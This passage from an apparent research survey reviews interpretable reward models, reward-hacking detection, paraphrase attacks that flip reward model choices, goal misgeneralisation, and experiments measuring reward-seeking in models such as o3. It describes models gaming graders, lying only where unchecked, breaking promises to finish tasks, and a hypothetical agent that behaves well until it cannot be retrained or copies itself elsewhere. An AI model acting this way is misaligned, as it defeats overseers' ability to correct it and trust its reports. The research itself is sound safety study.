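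A small error in $h$ can still be a large error in the score if it lies along $w$. Beigi and colleagues therefore train the autoencoder on both errors, with $\lambda$ setting the importance of the second:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\big(w^{\top}h-w^{\top}\hat h\big)^2$$

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the rewriting alone can change a score. They replaced a reward model's activity with the output of autoencoders trained on the original language model, without switching off any features. In the first ten layers, the score changed by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer, and in later layers the changes were much more erratic. The first ten layers are too early for a scorecard, because later layers still transform the features in ways that are not sums, but the size of the error shows why a scorecard needs a line for this error.

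An explanation based on a scorecard depends on three claims: that the terms add up to the score, that the names fit the features, and that changing a feature changes the score as you would expect from its name. Each claim can be true without the others. For example, the terms in any split of a reward can add up to the correct total even if their names are inaccurate.

### Sums that are exact by design

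Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, eliminate the reconstruction error by building the autoencoder into the reward model, which they call SARM. They first train an autoencoder on activations from halfway through a Llama 3 language model, using only the last token of each sentence so that the features represent whole statements rather than single words. They then discard the later layers, freeze the part of the autoencoder that computes the features, and add a single layer of weights on top. They train these weights and the remaining language model layers on about 80,000 pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair marked. The version built from an 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer.

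SARM defines its score as the sum of its terms, so the terms add up to the score exactly, whatever the features mean. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained features with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score was still an exact weighted sum of that layer's outputs. The table gives results on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models pick out good answers.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Overall score |
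|---|---|---|
| SARM | 4.3 | 73.6 |
| SARM, autoencoder trained on all tokens | 4.3 | 71.5 |
| SARM, randomly initialised layer | 4.3 | 68.4 |
| SARM, built from a smaller model | 2.7 | 64.2 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | not public | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 | 71.8 |

The largest part of SARM's lead over Skywork's model came from questions with several equally good answers, where SARM scored 79.6 and Skywork's model scored 71.7. Skywork's model did better on safety (94.2 to 91.3) and slightly better on factual accuracy. A readable reward model can therefore be competitive, but the small differences at the top of the table come from one result per model.

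Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, got a less favourable result when they trained SARM on a different set of comparisons. SARM picked the preferred answer 75.7% of the time, compared with 83.5% for an ordinary model with a single score. They suggest that features from general text may not match what matters in human preferences.

Their own model learns its components directly from the comparisons. It has several "experts", each of which scores the answer, and a router that decides from the question $x$ how much each expert counts:

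$$R(x,y)=\sum_k \pi_k(x)\,r_k(x,y)$$

The router's weights $\pi_k$ add up to 1, so this sum is exact too. Ordinary training spreads the weight almost evenly over experts that behave alike. Wang and colleagues add three penalties, which encourage the router to rely on few experts for each question, encourage it to use all of them across many questions, and reduce the correlation between the experts' outputs. With the penalties, the model reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the same architecture without them.

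If a task comes with a list of measured quantities, the terms of a learned reward can have reliable names from the start. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) learn a reward from people's comparisons of recorded episodes. Their algorithm estimates a score for each episode, spreads it evenly over the steps, and grows a tree of yes-or-no tests that groups steps with similar rewards. In their illustration, a step earns −1 if the state is below 0.5. Otherwise it earns 1 if the action is at least 0.6, and 0 if not. An episode with three steps at −1, two at 0 and five at 1 totals 2.

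Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks with about 600 comparisons each, roughly an hour of a person's time. When a program made the comparisons using the original reward, the method's agents performed as well or nearly as well as agents trained directly on that reward. With comparisons from 62 people, they did so on only two of the tasks.

One of the failures occurred in a task where a car had to drive to a goal. The learned tree correctly gave its highest reward for being within 1.16 units of the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow corridor and, inside the corridor, rewarded facing away from the goal. In the recorded episodes, the car always started facing right and succeeded most often when the goal was straight ahead, so successful episodes seldom left the corridor. Spreading credit evenly made staying in the corridor look valuable in itself. Reading the tree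 showed why the reward was wrong, even though the tree's terms added up and its names were accurate. This approach is hard to apply to language models because a written answer has no comparable list of distances and angles.

### Reconstructing a reward from behaviour

An auditor may have a trained language model but not the reward model that shaped it. Beigi and colleagues estimate the reward from answers sampled before and after training. They assume that training made each answer more likely in proportion to $e^{R}$, with the reward measured in suitable units. A new network then receives one answer from the trained model and four from the original model, and learns scores that identify the trained model's answer:

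$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ is from the trained model})=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

If the trained model's answer scores 2 and the others score 0, this probability is 65%. If the assumption about training holds, the method determines the reward up to a constant for each question.

To test the reconstruction, the researchers trained models on five known reward models and compared the reconstructed reward's scores with the known reward's scores. The rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, so the 0.89 in the abstract is the highest of the five. The two rewards also shared 89% to 93% of the answers in their top tenths, which matters because reward hacking occurs among high-scoring answers.

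Beigi and colleagues next split the reconstructed reward into features and look for those that contribute unusually much to known cases of hacking. If feature $i$ contributes $\bar H_i$ on average in hacked answers, and has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ in ordinary answers, its hacking index is

$$H_i=\frac{\bar H_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The method flags a feature if $\bar H_i$ is positive and the index exceeds 2. Suppose a feature for restating the question normally contributes 0.1 points to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and contributes 0.6 in hacked answers. Its index is 2.5, so the method flags it. A helpfulness feature that rises from 1.0 to 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, contributes more to the score, but its index is only 0.4, so the method doesn't flag it.

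For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, this procedure flagged 22 features in four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. The researchers used the flagged features' total contribution to tell hacked answers from ordinary ones in three kinds of hacking. A randomly chosen hacked answer had a larger contribution than an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time. For the reward itself, the figure was 68% to 72%. For overlong answers, a simple rule based on length reached 79%, compared with 88% for the flagged features.

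The abstract also reports precision above 90%, meaning more than nine in ten flagged answers were hacked. The detailed results give an average precision of 0.78 to 0.84 over all thresholds. Precision above 90% is therefore plausible only at a strict threshold, which would miss some hacked answers.

The method needs 100 to 500 examples of hacking to start with. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that someone must already know what hacking looks like in the task, so the scorecard is better suited to explaining a known problem than discovering a new one.

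### Whether the names fit

In these studies, except for the tree, a language model named the features and experts by reading text that strongly activated them and describing what the examples shared. These names can fit loosely, as SARM's published examples show. GPT-4o named one feature after ethical considerations, with themes of privacy and communication, but one of the feature's three examples is a routine closing line that invites further questions. It named another after calculations and programming, but two of that feature's three examples end with a final answer in a box, so "states a final answer" would fit those two just as well.

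A label can also describe the text's content even though the feature responds to its form. Sun and colleagues found a feature that was active on the pairs of asterisks that mark bold type, but a smaller GPT model had described it as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". In Beigi and colleagues' study, the labels for flagged features are based only on hacked answers, so they can't show whether those features are also active in good ones.

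Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, tested whether features that seem to represent good reasoning really do. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions written during GRPO training, and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on an ordinary language model's activations for these solutions. They used the reward only to choose the solutions.

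The researchers measured the separation between the two groups with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. Across all the features, the score was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 after they kept only the features that individually separated the groups and plotted the solutions in two dimensions. But a high score was expected, because they had chosen those features for how well they separated these same solutions.

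Much simpler classifiers could also tell the groups apart. The table gives the probability that each ranks a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Information available to the classifier | Probability |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases in the full text | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits or answer cues | 0.83 |
| Length, finished reasoning section and boxed answer | 0.70 |
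| Length only | 0.60 |

On held-out solutions, the full-text classifier scored 0.75. Boxed answers appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones, and the high-reward solutions were more than twice as long. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. The evidence is strong that the features fail to isolate reasoning, but weaker that they mainly track completeness instead, because the 0.70 result varied by 0.20 between test runs and the text classifier did almost as well without the answer cues. Other differences in wording probably also distinguish high-reward solutions from low-reward ones.

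An autoencoder that another group had trained on ordinary text gave a silhouette score of only 0.02, even with its 50 most discriminating features. The score of 0.79 therefore depended on training an autoencoder on the selected solutions.

Wang and colleagues tested more directly how well the names fit. A language model judged whether each of 200 test examples matched a component's description, and the researchers correlated these judgements with the component's activity. The average correlation was 0.38 for their experts, 0.29 for experts trained without the penalties and 0.09 for SARM's features. The comparison with SARM is rough because the two methods produce different kinds of component, but even 0.38 leaves much of the experts' activity unexplained. One expert, described as handling software engineering advice, had a correlation of −0.19, so it tended to be less active on examples that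 matched its description.

A smaller test used Reddit questions from four categories known in advance (academic, professional, cooking and fiction). Of the 50 questions that relied most on an expert, 84.8% belonged to its main category, compared with 60.8% without the penalties. This measure, called purity, can be high even when a model hardly divides the work among its experts. It reached 92% in one version that gave almost all the weight to a single expert.

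Even an accurate name for an expert leaves much of the score unexplained. The router's only input is the question, so the experts' names describe questions, such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". For a question about a dispute with neighbours, the router gave 98.9% of the weight to the professional expert. This weight shows which expert set the score, but not what in the answer raised or lowered it.

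### Changing a feature on purpose

Zhang and colleagues tested SARM by selecting the feature most closely associated with safe answers in one dataset, multiplying its weight by a constant, and scoring the answers in another dataset. Scores rose for good answers to safety questions and hardly changed for everything else, including bad answers to the same questions. Because a larger positive weight always raises the score wherever the feature is active, this pattern shows that the feature was active mainly on good answers to safety questions, which supports its name. The experiment covered one feature out of tens of thousands.

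Wang and colleagues changed the router's weights in a model trained on 40 preferences that can conflict, such as clarity and creativity. During training, each question stated which quality to favour. The researchers then removed that statement, found the expert most associated with each quality, and raised its weight. Giving that expert all the weight corrected more than 60% of the choices that were wrong without it. Averaged over all the weights they tried, the model scored 4.2 points higher than the best competing model. Raising the weight of a randomly chosen expert also changed many choices. The associations improved the result, but part of the effect came from differences between the experts.

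This difference between experts also makes it easier to adapt a model to a new preference. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues took a model trained on general preferences and adjusted only its router, using 50 examples of a new preference. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, compared with a rise of 9.6 points to 53.5% when the experts were trained without the penalties.

Sun and colleagues ran a test that is more demanding because it checks three predictions. They wrote 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain text, and found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. They then switched these features off in six reward models. If the features represent formatting, accuracy should rise when the wrong answer has the better formatting, fall when the right answer has it, and stay the same when the formatting is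 equal.

| Better-formatted answer | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong one | 46.2% | 53.5% | +7.3 |
| Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% | −1.0 |
| The right one | 88.1% | 83.0% | −5.1 |

All three results agree with the prediction, but the gap between the top and bottom rows shrank only partially, from 42 points to about 30. Other differences in style, such as length, may explain some of the remaining gap. Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the model's activity, without an autoencoder. That reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%, close to guessing, so separating the features first was important.

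The same feature can have a different role in another reward model. The researchers took the formatting features they had found in Skywork's model and switched them off in another model, Tulu. Accuracy rose by 28.4 points when the wrong answer had better formatting, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% when the right answer did, and by more than 10 points when the formatting was equal. The features' names were still accurate, but they did not predict how much Tulu's score depended on the features.

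Beigi and colleagues took a language model that refused too many harmless requests, subtracted the flagged features' contribution from its reward as a group, and retrained it. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the model still refused about 91% of harmful requests. This is good evidence that the flagged features together contributed to the problem, but it does not test whether each feature's name is accurate. It also does not show whether the language model had adopted any of these features as a goal.

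Another way to test a scorecard is to reword an answer. If a feature represents the answer's meaning, a paraphrase should leave the feature's term almost unchanged. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for paraphrases that reverse a reward model's choice. Each round, the procedure finds the five tokens in each answer that most affect the score and uses GPT-4o to reword them without changing the meaning. It stops when the choice reverses or after 15 rounds.

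On a set of conversations about harmful requests, the search reversed between 31% and 53% of the choices that four reward models had made correctly. The program was looking for worst cases, so ordinary rewording would reverse far fewer. Some paraphrases also changed the tone. In one example, a careful remark about drinking to relieve stress became a breezy comment that alcohol was the person's "go-to", which a human reader might also rate lower. Still, if small changes in wording can reverse a choice, a scorecard for one version of an answer may not hold for another with the same meaning.

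The researchers trained a classifier to detect the altered pairs from autoencoder features. On paraphrases by GPT-4o, it was at least 92% accurate for every reward model, while a classifier using raw activity was 51% to 56% accurate. For the one reward model they tested with paraphrases by Claude, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. The classifier had therefore partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's style, not just the features that make a choice unstable.

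In a reward model built on Qwen3-4B, switching off the features that rose most in altered answers corrected 44% of the choices that paraphrasing had reversed. It also spoiled 23% of the choices on unaltered answers and cut the RewardBench 2 score from 83.0 to 59.6. A learned correction to the reward score left the benchmark result at 83.0 but corrected only 33% of the reversed choices. The researchers selected the features by how much they changed, without naming them, so the experiment shows that the features affect the reward score but not what they represent.

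## What a readable reward says about the trained agent

Suppose every name on a reward's scorecard is accurate. An overseer then knows what earns reward, but usually wants to know what the trained agent will do, including when nobody is scoring it. The argument for using components in oversight gets from one to the other through four claims:

1. People can read what each component rewards.
2. Training makes the agent pursue what the components reward.
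3. The components keep their meaning in situations that did not occur in training.
4. If the agent pursues the wrong thing, people can correct it by changing a component.

The first claim can be false if a feature's name describes it poorly, or if a model learns to score well on a criterion without doing what the criterion's name describes. Even if the first claim is true, the other three need separate evidence.

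Making a reward readable does not by itself change the agent. If the training method sums the components before updating the agent, the updates are the same as for the undivided total.

### Fewer ways to earn the reward

Suppose two designers each train a two-legged robot to climb a mountain 15 kilometres to the east. The first gives a single reward at the summit, while the second rewards every step and deducts a little for each misplaced toe. If the first robot ever succeeds, it might have learned to walk, or it might have learned to exploit an error in the physics simulation and fling itself at the summit. The second designer's reward rules out most such solutions, so people can better predict what training will produce.

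This argument depends on which solutions the components exclude, not on how many components there are. Suppose ten yes-or-no choices distinguish the possible ways of climbing, and all 1,024 combinations reach the summit. Six components that each settle a different choice leave 16 combinations, but six that reward things every successful climber does, such as gaining height, leave all 1,024. Extra rewards can also encourage new solutions. Yin and colleagues' robots, for example, collected their subtask rewards and then stood idle.

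The contrast is also less sharp in practice, because the first robot would almost never reach the summit. When training on a distant reward succeeds, something else has usually guided the search, such as the rules of a game or a language model's knowledge of human writing, and this guidance also narrows the range of solutions. The solutions can still be unpredictable. MuZero learned chess and Go by planning with its own learned model of the game, and nobody could have predicted from its source code which moves it would play, only that they would tend to win.

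A dense reward restricts what the agent does during training, but it doesn't determine why the agent does it. Two robots could place every foot identically, one because it heads uphill and the other because it heads east. If the next mountain were to the west, they would go different ways.

### Reward as reinforcement

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. He rejects the view that training makes an agent adopt reward as a goal. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as one for grabbing any rubbish in the centre of the agent's view. The presses do not strengthen thoughts about the button, because those thoughts played no part in the action. Turner therefore expects agents to value things that accompanied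 reward in training, and to value reward itself only weakly, if at all.

In reply to the objection that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people care more about other things.

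On this account, an accurate component called "picked up the key" shows what earned the reward, but the agent may have learned to fetch keys, yellow objects or whatever lies in a certain corner. The account still gives designers a different reason to use components. If reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, a reward given at the step that earned it should strengthen fewer irrelevant ones than a reward given at the end of the episode. This is an inference from Turner's argument, and Turner does not compare the two timings.

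Turner later limited the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, such as PPO, without planning through a model of the environment. In the essay, Turner also concedes that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, because such thinking helps with both mazes and sonnets, while each specific skill helps only in its own setting. The essay leaves open what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Developers now train pretrained language models on a broad range of tasks.

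### Plans that the reward has not scored

An agent that plans ahead has to judge a plan before receiving any reward for it, so it uses values learned from earlier experience. Training keeps these values close to the reward in familiar situations, but they can differ from it in new ones, even if the designer wrote the reward perfectly. People do something similar when they refuse an addictive drug because they judge the plan to take it by their current values, even though taking it would be intensely rewarding.

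Researchers call this problem goal misgeneralisation. It differs from reward hacking, in which the reward itself scores the wrong behaviour highly. Reading the components can expose reward hacking. For example, an overseer might notice that a "tests passed" component also rewards a program that replaces the tests with a line that always returns "true". But reading them would not show what the agent's learned values favour in a situation it has never met.

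Components that penalise misconduct are also limited to what the grader detects. Suppose an "honesty" component subtracts 10 for each lie the grader catches. An agent that never lies and an agent that lies only where the grader cannot check both score 0, so training on this component does not favour the honest agent, despite the component's name.

The same gap affects attempts to correct an agent. When a boat in a racing game circles for points instead of finishing the course, its designers can edit the reward and train it again. A much more capable agent might foresee that edit, treat it as an obstacle, and behave well until nobody could retrain it. If it copied itself to another computer, a later update to the original would not change the copy. Reweighting the reward components may not help either, because an overseer with 100 components can choose only among combinations of them, and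 perhaps none produces a safe agent.

One reply is that feedback can teach a model not to cheat, just as it can teach it to solve equations. Such training may work in the cases developers test but fail in more extreme ones. Another is that language models learn much of their behaviour from human writing, so gaps in the reward matter less for them than for an agent that learns everything from reward. This protection weakens as more of a model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning.

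### When a label comes apart

A component can also lose its meaning. *Reward splintering for AI design* (Armstrong, 2021) describes "happiness" as a label for features that usually occur together, such as a feeling of well-being, smiling and saying one is happy. In one example, people talk to an AI and then click a button to report that they are happy or disappointed with the conversation. The AI later notices that smiles match the clicks almost perfectly. A reward for clicks, for smiles or for a mixture of the two would fit the training data.

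This ambiguity does no harm until the features stop occurring together. A smiling person might leave without clicking anything, or a bored one might click at random. Armstrong uses the term "reward splintering" for cases where rewards that agree on the training data lead to very different outcomes elsewhere. The AI's own actions can separate the features. For example, the law stays fixed while an AI is trained to enforce it, but a powerful AI might be able to change the law to suit its enforcement record.

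Adding components together can fail for a similar reason. Armstrong imagines an AI that works as both a police officer and a social worker. Each training example involves either a person's happiness or a law to enforce, but never both. The AI then faces a case where enforcing the law would make someone unhappy. Both components have clear names and fit all the data, but the data don't determine how to combine them.

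As remedies, Armstrong suggests that the AI ask people about the cases that best separate the candidate rewards and act conservatively while several candidates remain. Suppose one policy scores 1 on clicks and 0.3 on smiles, and another scores 0.6 on both. The first has the higher average, 0.65 against 0.6, but the second ranks higher under a cautious rule that compares each policy's lower score. Such a rule needs the candidates kept separate because of the limit that Skalse and Abate proved for single Markov rewards. Components can be used this way even if no one knows in advance which one is right.

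If an AI learns its reward by asking people questions, and can predict which reward each wording will lead to, it can choose its own reward by choosing the wording. Armstrong proposes training the AI to recognise manipulative questions from labelled examples, but expects that a sufficiently capable AI could influence those labels too.

A published reply to Armstrong points out that features can conflict even when circumstances stay the same. For example, a situation might match a desirable feature at 84% and an undesirable one at 52%. The reply suggests giving the undesirable match extra weight, which is another form of caution.

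### Testing whether a model follows its grader

An agent could satisfy every component without having any of them as a goal, by working out what its grader will reward. Researchers call this reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking using the example of a model that could rig its unit tests. A model that writes honest code because it expects a grader to catch the trick is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. The boat that circles for points is reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it has no concept of a grader.

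An honest model and a reward-seeking one behave alike whenever the grader rewards honesty. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models had learned about the grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained one copy of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority, such as users or the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They didn't use the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt because models can recognise such a prompt as a test.

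The documents need two authorities because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. Let $p$ be how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and the other authority does not, and let $q$ be how often it uses the same style when the preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

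A positive value means that the model favours the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please the developer's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most tests, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as the run went on, while their preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

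A further test replaced code style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. The last column converts the rates to the measure above.

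| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model was already breaking its promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents. Telling it that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest, even though its developer's leadership now supposedly wanted the opposite. A similar gap appeared when the model had a reason to falsify a report.

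Training that taught models to cheat also made them more sensitive to the grader. On one choice of code style, the average shift toward what the grader favoured rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This result suggests that reward-seeking depends on the model and its training, although Meinke, one of the researchers behind the o3 study, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

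These experiments varied what models had learned about the grader but did not vary whether the reward was split into components, so any conclusion about components is an inference. The promise-keeping result is the most relevant to correcting a model's behaviour. If overseers added an honesty component to a late o3 model's reward and the model knew about it, its behaviour might improve at once. But the improvement would depend on the model still expecting a grader that rewards honesty, so a good test result would not show that the correction would last.

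### Components or whatever the grader wants

Whether an agent learns the components or learns to please the grader may depend on how varied its training is. *Physics of RL* explores this with a small mathematical model, in which enough task variety lets reasoning about reward dominate by the end of training, even if it is very rare at first. Each time the starting probability of such reasoning falls by a given factor, the variety needed for it to dominate rises by a roughly constant factor.

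Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and the researchers tested it on several training set-ups. It decomposes the causes of a change in behaviour rather than the reward.

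Training on a variety of tasks could favour reasoning about the grader. Suppose training adds 10 to the log-odds of a strategy that earns reward on every task, and proportionally less to a habit that earns reward on only some tasks.

| Kinds of task | Gain for a habit that suits one kind | Gain for reasoning about the grader | Change in relative odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | × 148 |
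| 5 | 2 | 10 | × 2,981 |

If reasoning about the grader starts out 1,000 times rarer than the habit, it stays rarer when there are two kinds of task but becomes about three times as common as the habit when there are five.

This suggests that the number of named components matters less than how often each one recurs. If every report earns reward for citing sources, the agent practices citing sources on every task, as in the first row. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics differ from question to question, so a habit that suits one criterion may seldom earn reward again, while guessing what the judge will look for could help every time. Nobody has tested this prediction in the work described here, and real habits overlap more than the calculation assumes.

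Some evidence suggests that training on named qualities can change behaviour more widely. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. After 100 steps of GRPO, the open model GPT-OSS-20B showed more of these traits in subjects outside its training and resisted prompts that pushed it towards a harmful persona. The results were much weaker on other models, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room to improve.

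A model that had learned to please graders could also do well on those tests. Højmark and colleagues' method could separate the two explanations. After training a model to cite sources, researchers could give one copy documents in which the grader no longer counts sources but users still want them, and give another copy documents in which the grader still counts sources but users no longer want them. If only the first copy stopped citing sources, the model would have been following the grader rather than the component's name.
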